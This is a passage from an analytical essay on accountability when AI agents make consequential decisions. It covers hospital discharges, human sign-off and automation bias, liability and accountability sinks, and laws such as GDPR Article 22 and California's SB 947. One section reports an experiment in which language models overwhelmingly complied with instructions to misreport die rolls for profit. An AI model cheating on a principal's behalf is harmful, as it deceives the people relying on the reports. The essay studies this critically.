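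Kwon agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not reported it. Jose, in *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, notes that OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic both acknowledged that they could choose whether to report such breaches. The forum therefore depended on the company to tell it there was anything to ask about. After such a hearing, a company might well decide not to report its next breach.

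The government proposed to change this. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review and planned to introduce a law in 2027. AI companies would have to report incidents quickly to a new regulator, which could impose significant penalties. The review also suggested an offence of "failure to prevent", which a company would commit if its model engaged in harmful conduct that the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop. Like vicarious liability, the offence would make a company answer for something it did not do, but prosecutors would not need to find a human wrongdoer or attribute a guilty mind to the agent.

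### Naming an individual as well

When a company is fined, its shareholders bear the cost, and the people who made the decisions may lose no money. A public hospital pays a fine out of its budget for treating patients. Legislators sometimes respond by making a specific person accountable along with the organisation.

In February 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, its former chief executive Jeffrey Skilling told Congress that he was not an accountant. That summer, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which was meant to make this defence harder to use. The chief executive and chief financial officer of a company listed in the United States must personally certify its financial reports and take responsibility for the controls behind them. An executive who wilfully certifies a report she knows is false risks a fine of up to $5 million and 20 years in prison.

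A chief executive who certifies her company's accounts under the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act can leave their preparation to others, but she must be sure enough of them to sign. This gives her a strong reason to ask questions beforehand, and many executives make the managers below them sign similar statements. But a prosecutor still has to prove what she knew. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under the Act. All five of HealthSouth's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty over a fraud of about $2.7 billion, but Scrushy maintained that they had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

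British legislators relied less on proof of what managers knew. After the financial crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped blame by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Since 2016, the Senior Managers Regime has required banks to give regulators a written statement of each senior manager's responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can act against the manager for failing to take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably have taken.

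Regulators have held an executive personally accountable for his part in a software failure. In 2018, the bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many customers could not access their money. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023, they also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had not done enough to make sure that the system's supplier was ready. They asked him about his own decisions, such as how far to trust the supplier's assurances, although he had not written the software or locked out any customer himself.

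A hospital could treat its AI agent in the same way, by making one executive responsible for testing it, monitoring it and withdrawing it if necessary. This would reduce the problem of many hands without requiring anyone to decide individual cases. It would also partly satisfy premise 5, because the executive would have her own reasons for everything the regulator asked about. Unlike the regulator, however, the patient might ask why the agent sent him home.

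Naming a person as accountable for an automated system is fair only if she has real power over it. If a hospital named a junior manager who could neither delay an AI agent's introduction nor switch it off, it would only gain someone to punish.

### Accountability sinks

In 1999, KLM airline staff at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport put 440 squirrels through a shredder because the animals had arrived without the right papers. The economist Dan Davies tells the story in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024). The Dutch authorities had ordered the animals destroyed under their rules, the airline had a procedure for following such orders, and the staff handling the squirrels apparently could not do anything else.

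Davies calls such an arrangement an accountability sink. It cuts the connection between the people harmed by a decision and anyone who could change it, so their complaints have no effect on the system. A rule book, a contract or a computer program can do this. Humans carried out every step at Schiphol, so keeping humans in the process does not prevent an accountability sink.

Legal liability does not ensure that an organization deals properly with complaints about its automated decisions. An airline employee agreed with Moffatt that the chatbot was wrong, but Moffatt still needed a tribunal to get the money. Many people with a claim worth a few hundred dollars would have given up, and an airline could reasonably expect that. A hospital might likewise pay every patient who sued it and still not learn from its mistakes, because its complaints staff read from a script and never spoke to the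 people who set the AI agent's threshold for discharge.

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, describe a related danger in government, which they call an ethics sink. It is a responsibility gap that nobody notices because people wrongly treat an AI system as the one responsible. They argue that public bodies must attribute all responsibility for what they do to human beings:

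1. A public body has legitimate power only if citizens can trace its decisions to people who answer to elected officials.
2. Holding those people responsible works because they reliably care about penalties, such as losing a job or going to prison.
3. Engineers can design an AI system to respond to penalties, but they or an attacker can just as easily remove the response or delete its memory.
4. So responsibility has to rest with humans, who need both the discretion to act differently and something to lose.

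The third step seems right for present systems and does not depend on whether a machine could be conscious. The last step is less secure, because organisations respond to penalties too. Schmitz and Bryson allow for this at one point, adding "or at least of legal entities" when they write about keeping accountability with humans. Their argument would exclude a ministry that was accountable only as an institution if nobody inside it had anything to lose when it failed, but it gives no reason to reject an organisation that can show who bears the penalties.

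Schmitz and Bryson do not require a human to make each decision. They compare AI systems to the procedures and precedents that civil servants already rely on, and set conditions for using these systems. Staff need not understand a system's inner workings, but they must be able to verify that its output is correct, at least within a range fixed in advance. The careful hospital could probably claim that its 200,000 test cases meet this requirement.

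Another of Schmitz and Bryson's conditions, moral diversity, is harder to satisfy. They think having civil servants with different moral views helps keep a public service stable, because some of these people will question an instruction or report wrongdoing. A ministry that replaced them with one AI system could lose this safeguard even if the system made fewer mistakes.

### When an organisation's answer is enough

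None of the three forums objected that a human should have made the decision. Rivers did not suggest that Air Canada should have had an employee answer Moffatt's question, and the British Parliament designed a scheme for cars that nobody is driving. This is good evidence that institutions will let an organisation answer for what a machine did. It is weaker evidence about discharging patients or sentencing defendants, because the chatbot, the car and OpenAI's agent were not passing judgement on anybody.

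An organisation's answer is likely to be enough when the person affected mainly wants a remedy that the organisation can provide. Moffatt wanted a refund. The man with chest pain wants more, but a hospital could do much to satisfy him. It could accept liability for every discharge that would have been negligent if a doctor had made it, so that he would not lose his compensation because a machine made the mistake. It could let him question someone with the authority to order new tests or change the agent's threshold. A regulator could check a sample of discharges itself, instead of waiting for the hospital to report its own mistakes the way OpenAI did.

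The hospital might still have no reason for discharging him that anyone there would defend. How much this matters depends on what was at stake. Few people would insist on a better explanation for a wrong fare, but someone a court had sent to prison could reasonably refuse to accept compensation in place of reasons.

Accountability after the fact also comes too late to help a patient. At Schiphol, one person with the authority to wait for the papers could have saved the squirrels. A nurse who saw that the man was grey and sweating might have stopped his discharge despite the agent's conclusion from his blood tests, but only if the hospital had given her the power to do so and she was willing to use it.

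## Human approval without human judgement

A hospital could require a doctor to approve every discharge that its AI agent proposes, which would give her the power to stop a bad one. This kind of sign-off seems to meet both requirements, because a human has the last word and the patient knows whose name is on the form. But if the doctor approves whatever the agent proposes, the agent is in effect still making the decisions, and her signature only shows the patient whom to blame.

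### Four mistakes in 400 files

Suppose the doctor has 400 proposed discharges to review in an eight-hour day. She has 72 seconds for each patient if she never takes a break. In that time she has to open the file, read the blood tests and the heart tracing, compare them with the proposal and record her decision. If she needed ten minutes to form a view of her own, she could review only 48 patients, and the hospital would need nine doctors to get through the list.

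If the agent is wrong in 1% of cases, four of the 400 proposals are mistakes, and nothing distinguishes them from the other 396. A doctor who approved all 400 without opening them would be right 99% of the time, so the hospital can't tell from her accuracy whether she reads the files. The improved agent is wrong once in a thousand cases, so she would see a mistake about once every two and a half days. She would get less practice at spotting mistakes and have more reason to trust the agent, so greater accuracy probably makes it harder to keep reviewing carefully.

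The hospital could measure how well she reviews by slipping files with known mistakes into her list. If she stopped six out of ten, it could estimate that she misses 40% of the agent's real mistakes, or between one and two a day at the 1% error rate.

The Decision Lab's *Aligning AI Deployment With Human Accountability* describes an algorithm that the Austrian Public Employment Service introduced to group jobseekers by their predicted chances of finding work. The algorithm gave lower scores to women, older people, people with health problems and people from outside the European Union. Its supporters described it as a second opinion for caseworkers, but Austrian regulators pointed out that caseworkers had heavy caseloads and very little time for each person. Caseworkers can hardly treat the score as a second opinion if they don't have time to form their own.

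### What reviewers miss

More time would not solve the whole problem, because people tend to rely too heavily on automated advice even when it is wrong. Researchers call this automation bias and often study it by giving people wrong advice on purpose.

In a 2021 pilot, *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, 50 general practitioners diagnosed skin lesions and then saw advice from a fictitious AI system. When the advice was right, the share of correct diagnoses in everyday cases rose by 13.2 percentage points. When it was wrong, the share fell by 24 points, and the doctors' confidence in their decisions rose by 5.7 points. A reviewer may therefore feel sure of her decision only because the system agrees with her.

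Two years later, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reported a larger experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They worked through two cases alone and six with an AI model's predictions. In three of the six, the model was systematically biased. About half of the participants also saw an explanation highlighting the parts of the X-ray the model had used.

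Without AI, the participants were right 73.0% of the time. The predictions changed this as follows, in percentage points:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations seem to have reduced the harm from the biased model by about two points, but a difference that small could be due to chance. The explanations should have made some of the model's mistakes easy to see. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows an X-ray on which the biased model had highlighted the collarbones and spine, which reveal a patient's age but are outside the lungs. The patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians agreed with the model that he did.

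Newer studies show that AI advice can make doctors more accurate overall and still leave this weakness in place. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (2025), primary care doctors and medical students diagnosed ear infections from 21 pictures. The fictitious AI was right about 18 and wrong about three. With its advice, overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75%, but the gap in accuracy between the 18 pictures and the other three widened. This is weak evidence that the wrong advice misled anyone, because participants found those three pictures harder even without advice, and good advice on the rest would have widened the gap by itself, but the study does show that a higher average can hide cases that did not improve as much.

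The benefit can be larger still. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), doctors included the right diagnosis in their top three in 62.3% of consultations without AI and 74.6% with it, after statistical adjustment. These doctors were using AI to help them think through their own consultations rather than approving a finished proposal.

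The experiments may overstate how well a reviewer would do with 400 files. The AI was wrong in one picture out of seven in the ear study and biased in half of the assisted cases in the X-ray study, so participants did not have to stay alert through a hundred correct proposals to find one mistake. A doctor in a real emergency department might do better by looking at the patient, but only if the hospital has her review patients and not just files. (Whether a reviewer prevents more mistakes than she adds is a separate question.)

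### The moral crumple zone

People may still hold a reviewer responsible for mistakes she had little chance of catching. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this problem a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the human nearest to an automated system takes the blame when the system fails, despite having had limited control over it. Unlike a car's crumple zone, this protects the technology at the operator's expense.

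One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly the plane themselves. The plane began to stall, and one pilot kept raising its nose when he should have lowered it. Two of the three pilots had flown mainly highly automated Airbus planes, in which they spent more time monitoring the computer than flying. The controls also didn't show either pilot when the other was pushing the opposite way. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus knew about the sensor problem and had started replacing the part on other planes.

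Elish traces this one-sided blame partly to the rules for certifying autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, even though people are bad at taking over suddenly in an emergency. The autopilot on Flight 447 met that standard, so the pilots were the only part of the system that could officially have failed. A hospital can create the same situation by describing its AI agent as a tool that only makes suggestions, because every wrongful discharge then counts as the mistake of the doctor who accepted the suggestion.

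Operators are not always blamed when automation fails. Elish contrasts these cases with the overdoses from the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine. Its operators could learn of a malfunction only from patients who felt pain, and investigators had spent months on the causes before the public heard about the accidents. The press blamed the computer. A moral crumple zone seems more likely to form where the operator could, at least in theory, have stepped in. A sign-off puts the doctor in that position, because it gives her an opportunity to stop each mistake, even if she cannot realistically use it.

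Elish wrote about how the press and the public assign blame, not about legal liability, but one of her cases ended in a criminal conviction. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian. The car was a Volvo whose own emergency braking would probably have stopped it in time, but Uber's software switched this off when the car was driving itself. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to take over in an emergency, but she had been looking down, and police said she was streaming a television programme.

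Shepardson (2023), in *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*, reports that prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged Vasquez, the backup driver, with negligent homicide, and she eventually pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. American crash investigators had faulted both her and Uber, which had done too little to stop its drivers from becoming complacent.

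Vasquez was partly to blame. A driver who watched the road would have had a fair chance of saving Herzberg, and Vasquez chose to look at a phone. But Uber designed a job that consisted of watching a car drive itself properly for hours, and it knew, or should have known, that people do this badly. Uber can also be to blame even though she was convicted. Elish's point is that people tend to stop looking for others at fault once they have blamed the person in the driving seat.

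### Liability sinks

Doctors in the United Kingdom have good legal reasons to worry about being blamed as Vasquez was. *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) compares a doctor who signs off an AI system's recommendations to a heat sink. The doctor draws liability away from everyone who designed, bought and installed the system, as the metal in a heat sink draws heat away from a chip. Tom Lawton, who runs clinical AI at a group of hospitals in Bradford, declares as a competing interest that he could become a liability sink himself.

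The paper explains why a patient's lawyer would choose to sue the doctor. To sue the software company under product liability, the patient has to identify a defect and prove that it harmed him, which can require expensive experts. The main statute dates from 1987 and does not appear to treat software as a product unless it comes with hardware. A negligence claim against the doctor needs less evidence, and her employer, which is vicariously liable, can pay. She could try to recover part of the money from the software company, but she would face the same difficulties as the patient, and the company's contract may rule it out.

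This arrangement has an advantage for the patient. Vicarious liability requires a human wrongdoer, and the doctor who approved his discharge after 72 seconds can be one. If a court finds her negligent, the hospital has to compensate him, but she then takes the blame for a workload that the hospital chose.

*Artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making*, a 2023 ethics paper, argues that a lawsuit harms the doctor professionally and personally even if the hospital pays. It also argues that developers have too little incentive to improve a system when somebody else is liable for its mistakes. A professional regulator can stop an incompetent doctor from practising, but nobody has the same power over the companies that write the software. Lawton and colleagues add that doctors involved in serious mistakes can suffer depression and post-traumatic stress. Many cope by learning from what went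 wrong, which is difficult if nobody can tell them why the system made its recommendation.

Some doctors expect to be blamed if they trust an AI and a patient comes to harm. For *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* (2025), researchers interviewed physicians about AI in psychiatry. One imagined a psychiatrist who trusted the machine and whose patient then died by suicide. "It's still the psychiatrist's fault, you know," the physician said. Others were unsure whether the doctor, the hospital or the developer would be blamed.

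Lawton and colleagues would rather change the doctor's job than excuse her from liability. They propose a system that predicts the outcomes of each treatment instead of recommending one. For a patient with diabetes, it might predict his blood sugar and his risk of a heart attack under each option, and he and the doctor would then choose together. She could reasonably accept liability for a choice she understood and helped to make. The design saves the doctor hardly any time, so it suits a consultation about starting insulin better than a list of 400 discharges.

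### What delegation does to the person who delegates

A manager who places a reviewer between the AI agent and the patient may gain even if the reviewer catches nothing. *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) measured this gain in a four-player game. Player A could divide 20 points fairly, with 5 for each player, or unfairly, with 9 each for A and B and 1 each for the other two. A could also leave the choice to B, who then had to make it. One of the other two players could then pay 1 point to take away up to 7 points from the rest. Each point was worth 3 Swiss francs.

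When B chose the unfair division, the others punished mainly B and almost spared A, although A had handed over the decision knowing that B would profit from being unfair. Players in A's position apparently understood this, since they delegated three times as often when punishment was possible. About 40% of the Bs chose the unfair division, so delegating earned A an average of 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 5 = 6.6 points before any punishment, compared with 5 for choosing the fair division. When the researchers repeated the game over ten rounds, delegation became more common and the punishers did not become harsher on A.

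In another version, A could delegate only to a computerised die. This also moved some of the blame away from A, but less than delegating to a person did. The comparison suggests why an organisation might like to have a human sign off on an AI agent's work, although an agent differs from a die in that its owner chooses it and can test it. The reviewer may take blame that would otherwise stay with the managers who bought the agent. She is also in a worse position than B, who chose freely between two simple options and knew exactly what each would do.

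Delegating to a machine can also make people less honest. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, had people roll a die in private ten times and paid them more for reporting higher numbers. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others instructed a machine to do so. The share who were honest depended on how they gave the instructions:

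| How the rolls were reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| In person | about 95% |
| By a machine, using explicit rules for each number | about 75% |
| By a machine trained on an example data set the person chose | about 50% |
| By a machine given a goal, on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In the experiment, people cheated most when they did not have to spell out what the machine should do. A hospital manager who would never tell a doctor to send sick patients home might raise the priority an agent gives to keeping beds free, without thinking of it as the same thing. The stakes in the experiment were at most 60 cents, so it is weak evidence of how often managers would do this when someone's life was at risk.

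The researchers then let people write instructions in ordinary language, for either a human or a language model. They found no evidence that people asked the models for more cheating than they asked of other humans. When asked to cheat as much as possible, the models overwhelmingly complied, whereas about half of the human agents refused and reported honestly, even though they would have earned more by complying. Firm prohibitions written for the specific task reduced the models' compliance but did not usually eliminate it. The experiments used older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer ones may refuse more often.

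One of the better arguments for involving a human is that they might refuse to go along with an improper decision, as a doctor might refuse to help an insurer deny valid claims. But a reviewer provides this protection only if she recognises an improper decision and can refuse to approve it.

### Laws that require human oversight

Governments often respond to worries about automated decisions by requiring a human to oversee them. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveyed 41 such policies. Some prohibited decisions made solely by an algorithm, some required that officials be free to override it, and some demanded "meaningful" human input. Green argued that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them, for the reasons the reviewer experiments illustrate. He thought the policies also did harm, because they made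 it easier for agencies to adopt faulty algorithms and blame front-line staff for the results.

Green proposed that the agency should instead have to justify using an algorithm for a decision at all, and show evidence that its staff could oversee the algorithm in the way it claimed, before using it. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and the evidence. Under this approach, a hospital that promised a doctor would check each discharge would have to show how many planted mistakes its doctors caught at the speed they would be working.

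Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act addresses some of Green's concerns. It requires developers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand each system's abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override or ignore it, and stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

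These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them shortly beforehand. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for those in products that EU safety law already regulates.

The Act is more specific than many of the policies Green criticised, because it specifies what overseers must be able to do rather than only requiring that they exist. But it sets no minimum time for each case, and warning overseers about automation bias may not protect them against it. A hospital could train its reviewer and provide an override button, assign the reviewer 400 files a day, and still claim to have complied. Whether that claim succeeded would depend on how strictly regulators and courts read words such as "effectively".

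### What a real sign-off requires

According to Zhu and colleagues, accountability requires enough understanding for the responsibility in question, access to the evidence, authority to decide and opportunities to respond. A hospital could check whether the doctor with 400 files has these, and also whether the doctor has enough time and protection.

She has to be competent to judge both the patient and the agent, but medical training only teaches her to judge the patient. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7% of participants in the chest X-ray experiment did not know that an AI model could be systematically biased against certain groups of patients. Practising on real examples of the agent's mistakes would probably teach her more than a general warning. The Decision Lab cites research in which such practice reduced complacency without removing it.

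She also needs enough time. The hospital can work out how much by timing doctors as they review files without the agent. If each file takes ten minutes, a target of 400 files a day is evidence that the hospital does not expect her to review them.

The evidence must let her reach her own conclusion. If the screen shows only the agent's proposal and a summary the agent wrote, she has nothing to test the proposal against. She should have the original blood tests and heart tracing, and be able to see or phone the patient. The Decision Lab recommends that reviewers record a first judgement before they see the system's answer. This would also leave a record of her actual reasons, which the man with chest pain could later ask her about.

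The doctor's refusal has to stop the discharge. If she can only add a note to the file while the discharge goes ahead, or if a manager routinely reverses her refusals, she doesn't control the decision. Elish also discusses the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, who knew in 1979 that something was wrong but had neither the information nor the authority to correct it. English solicitors face a similar test after *Mazur*, since they must actually direct and control the work they delegate.

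Finally, refusing must be safe for her. A doctor who stops a discharge keeps a bed occupied, slows down the list and may turn out to be wrong. If the hospital ranks its doctors by speed, or questions only those who disagree with the agent, she will learn to agree. The threat of a lawsuit also pushes her to agree. Mock jurors were much harsher on radiologists who had missed something that AI had flagged. The hospital could counter these pressures by reviewing a sample of her approvals as closely as her refusals and by promising not to penalise refusals made for good reasons.

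A record of refusals is a simple check on all five conditions. At 400 files a day, she would review 80,000 in 200 working days, and an agent with an error rate of 1% would make about 800 mistakes among them. If she refused nothing, she missed every one. A number of refusals near zero would show that her signature was a formality, though a high number would not prove that she was reviewing well, since she might be refusing the wrong files.

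A doctor who meets all five conditions can properly answer for a discharge, even on a strict reading of premise 5, but she does most of the work she would do without the agent. If the hospital wants a real sign-off for all 400 patients, it has to pay nine doctors, and the agent saves it very little.

### How much control is enough

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, offer a way to judge control without requiring a human to approve each decision. They argue that a person can be part of a decision and still lack control over it, for instance because she has too little information, and that someone further away can have it. They set two conditions:

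- **Tracking:** the system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter for those reasons.
- **Tracing:** it is possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person involved in its design or use, who understands what it can do and appreciates that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

The agent failed the tracking condition when it sent the man home partly because of his flu vaccination. His raised blood test gave the hospital's doctors strong reason to keep him, and the agent's output did not respond to that reason as it should have. A doctor's signature after 72 seconds would not have corrected this failure. The signature also would not have met the tracing condition if the doctor did not understand how the agent might go wrong.

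An agent that applies the department's own discharge rule meets these conditions better. Its behaviour follows a reason the head of the department holds, and changes when a patient's test results change. She understands the rule and accepts that patients may blame her if it is unsafe. By that standard, the head has more control over the discharges without ever seeing the forms than a colleague who signs 400 of them a day.

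The conditions don't settle whose reasons a system must track, or how reliably. An insurer's system that denies valid claims may track the insurer's reasons perfectly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can reply that a wish to avoid paying is not a relevant *moral* reason, but somebody still has to decide whose reasons are relevant when a hospital needs beds and a patient wants to stay. Tracking is also a matter of degree, since the agent that failed this man responded properly to almost all other patients.

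Someone who defends requiring a human decision can object that the head of the department did not look at the man with chest pain, and that a rule applied to thousands of people may overlook what is unusual about him. This is a fair objection to relying on rules alone, but meeting it would require a doctor to examine him and think about his case, and having her sign the agent's proposal does not ensure that she does either.

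## Which decisions to reserve, and the cost in errors

Having a doctor examine every patient and think about each case would be expensive, and the hospital's doctors also make more mistakes than its agent. Few people would accept the expense and the extra mistakes for every decision. Traffic lights decide who crosses a junction first, and hardly anyone wants a police officer to do it instead. Premise 1 requires an accountable decision-maker only for "some decisions", so a defender of the argument has to explain which ones.

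### Marks of a decision that needs a human

Suppose a judge sends a burglar to prison for three years, a warehouse dismisses a packer for working too slowly, a clinic renews a patient's blood pressure tablets, and a bank cuts a customer's credit limit from £5,000 to £2,000. People who want humans to make such decisions usually appeal to one or more of five features:

| | Prison sentence | Dismissal | Prescription renewal | Credit limit |
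|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coercive public power | Yes | No | No | No |
| Relationship of trust | Hardly | To some extent | Yes | Hardly |
| Value judgement with no agreed answer | Yes | Often | Rarely | Rarely |
| Reasons owed to one individual | Yes | Usually | Mainly after a refusal | Often |
| Irreversible harm | Yes | Sometimes | Rarely, but a mistake can kill | Rarely |

The burglar has to go to prison whether or not he accepts the sentence, while the bank's customer can try another bank. Because the burglar is coerced, he has a strong claim to a forum that can overturn the decision, but this does not show that a human must make the original decision. The state also enforces speed camera fines, which can be issued with almost no human involvement, and most drivers seem content with this as long as they can challenge the fine in court.

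Patients tell doctors things they would hide from strangers, and they rely on doctors to put their interests first. Of the four decisions, trust matters most to the prescription renewal and least to the prison sentence, since a burglar does not need to believe that the judge is on his side. Yet few people would say that renewing a prescription needs a human more than sentencing does. The relationship with a doctor also exists for the patient's benefit, so he can choose to do without it for routine matters, as Doctronic's users in Utah already do.

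A better reason to reserve a decision is that it depends on a value judgement. Two judges can agree on every fact about the burglar and still disagree about whether he deserves two years or four. Accuracy needs a standard of correctness, and people have not agreed on one for sentencing. An agent trained on past sentences might match them 99% of the time, but that would not make it better at sentencing than the judges it copied, and it would do little to reassure a defendant who thinks courts have always punished burglars too harshly. The usual reason for preferring an AI agent, that it makes fewer mistakes, therefore hardly applies.

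Parliament could supply a standard by fixing a scale of sentences and having an agent apply it. The scale would work well until a burglar raised a circumstance it did not cover, such as having stolen to pay off a man who was threatening his daughter. Somebody would have to decide how much that should count, and if the agent did, it would impose a value judgement that no legislator had made and no judge was prepared to defend.

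The burglar can also expect reasons specific to his case, but so can the bank's customer. American lenders must tell people the main reasons for refusing them credit, whether an employee or a program made the decision. The law can therefore require reasons for a decision without requiring that a human make it.

A defendant expects a hearing as well as reasons. He should be able to tell the judge something that changes her mind before she passes sentence. Human Rights Watch's *Can Algorithms Save Us from Human Error?* (2019) accepts that an algorithm's sentences may be more rational than those of a hungry or prejudiced judge, but makes the stronger claim that it "offends human dignity" to relieve the judge of responsibility for them. The essay does not explain why this matters more than the extra years a prejudiced judge might impose. The need for a hearing is easier to defend, because nobody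 can list in advance everything about a defendant that might deserve weight.

Irreversible harm is perhaps the most common reason for wanting a human to decide, but by itself it favors whichever person or machine makes the fewest mistakes, because avoiding a mistake matters more when nobody can undo it. Car makers let a sensor fire the airbag for this reason. Irreversibility does justify delay and second opinions where there is time for them, as there is before a court sends a burglar to prison for three years.

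None of these features is enough on its own. The case for a human judge is strong because several of them occur together when the state uses force against someone who cannot go elsewhere, based on a disputed value judgement about him. The dismissal is a mixed case. An agent can count the boxes the packer filled each hour, but someone has to judge whether the company should dismiss her for slowing down while her son was in hospital. The warehouse could automate the count and reserve the judgement for a manager. For the renewal and the credit limit, it seems enough that an identifiable person or organisation answers for the decision.

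### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Under European law, whether a decision is reserved to humans depends mainly on how much it affects someone. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if a law allows it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, put their case and contest the decision.

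An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by dividing a decision between a machine and a human. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA about her data, it told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores. It withheld the factors it used and their weights, claiming they were trade secrets, and said that the lenders made the actual decisions.

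The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counts as a decision because of this factual finding. The ruling does not settle whether the score would still be a decision if banks ignored low scores more often.

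If only the lender's refusal had counted as a decision, the lender would have had a duty to explain OQ's score without knowing how it was calculated, while SCHUFA, which did know, would have had no duty to explain it. The ruling also means that a bank cannot turn an automated refusal into a human one by having an employee confirm every low score.

Article 22 applies no matter how accurate the scores are, which fits premise 4. A law that authorises automated decisions must include accuracy among its safeguards, by requiring organisations to use sound statistical methods and minimise errors. But Article 22 is weaker than the human-decision requirement, because people can consent to an automated decision. If they do, Article 22 mainly guarantees that they can bring in a human afterwards.

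### A letter that nobody decided to send

An Australian case shows that insisting on a human decision can harm the person affected. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), Joseph Pintarich owed about A$1.16 million, including roughly $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the tax office to cancel the interest. An official typed details into a template, and a computer produced a letter agreeing to accept $839,115.43, which it described as including interest. The official did not read the letter before it went out. Pintarich showed it to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time.

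The tax office later maintained that it had not yet decided about the interest, and in 2016 it cancelled only part of the interest. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains that Pintarich argued the office had no power to do this because it had already made its decision in the letter.

Two of the three judges on the Federal Court of Australia rejected his argument. They held that a decision generally requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it in an outward act. The letter was an outward act, and the judges agreed that it naturally meant the payment would settle the whole debt. But the official had reached no conclusion about the interest, so there was no decision to cancel it. In October 2018, the High Court refused to hear a further appeal, according to The Tax Institute (2018).

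Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the expectation that a decision involves a human mental process might soon be "an artefact of the past", since departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk. In his view, an agency should not be able to disown something it had issued in the form of a decision merely because its official had meant something else.

Kerr's view is better for accountability. The majority's test let the tax office go back on its own letter because no human had thought about the matter, and an agency that automated everything could use the same excuse every time. The majority called the situation unusual and accepted that their test might not suit every issue. Australia's parliament has also avoided the problem in some areas by providing that a computer's decision counts as the agency's own. Still, denying that a decision exists because no human made it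 is different from requiring a human to make one, and it left Pintarich with neither a human decision nor an agency that would stand by the machine's.

### Dismissal, medicine and weapons

California chooses which decisions to reserve by their subject. On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law on automated decisions at work, which takes effect in July 2027. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If they rely primarily on one, a human must corroborate its output, and they may not use any output that the human fails to corroborate or finds misleading. They must also give the employee a written notice with the contact details of a person who can say more about the decision.

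The law lets the human corroborate the output with personnel files or interviews, but also with the data the system itself used. If a faulty scanner had missed half the packer's boxes, the scanner's records would appear to confirm that she was slow. The National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026) notes that the law does not define "primarily relies". The civil penalty is $500 per violation. The drafts in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that an earlier version let workers sue for damages. The final law leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, so the packer has to persuade one of them to take up her case.

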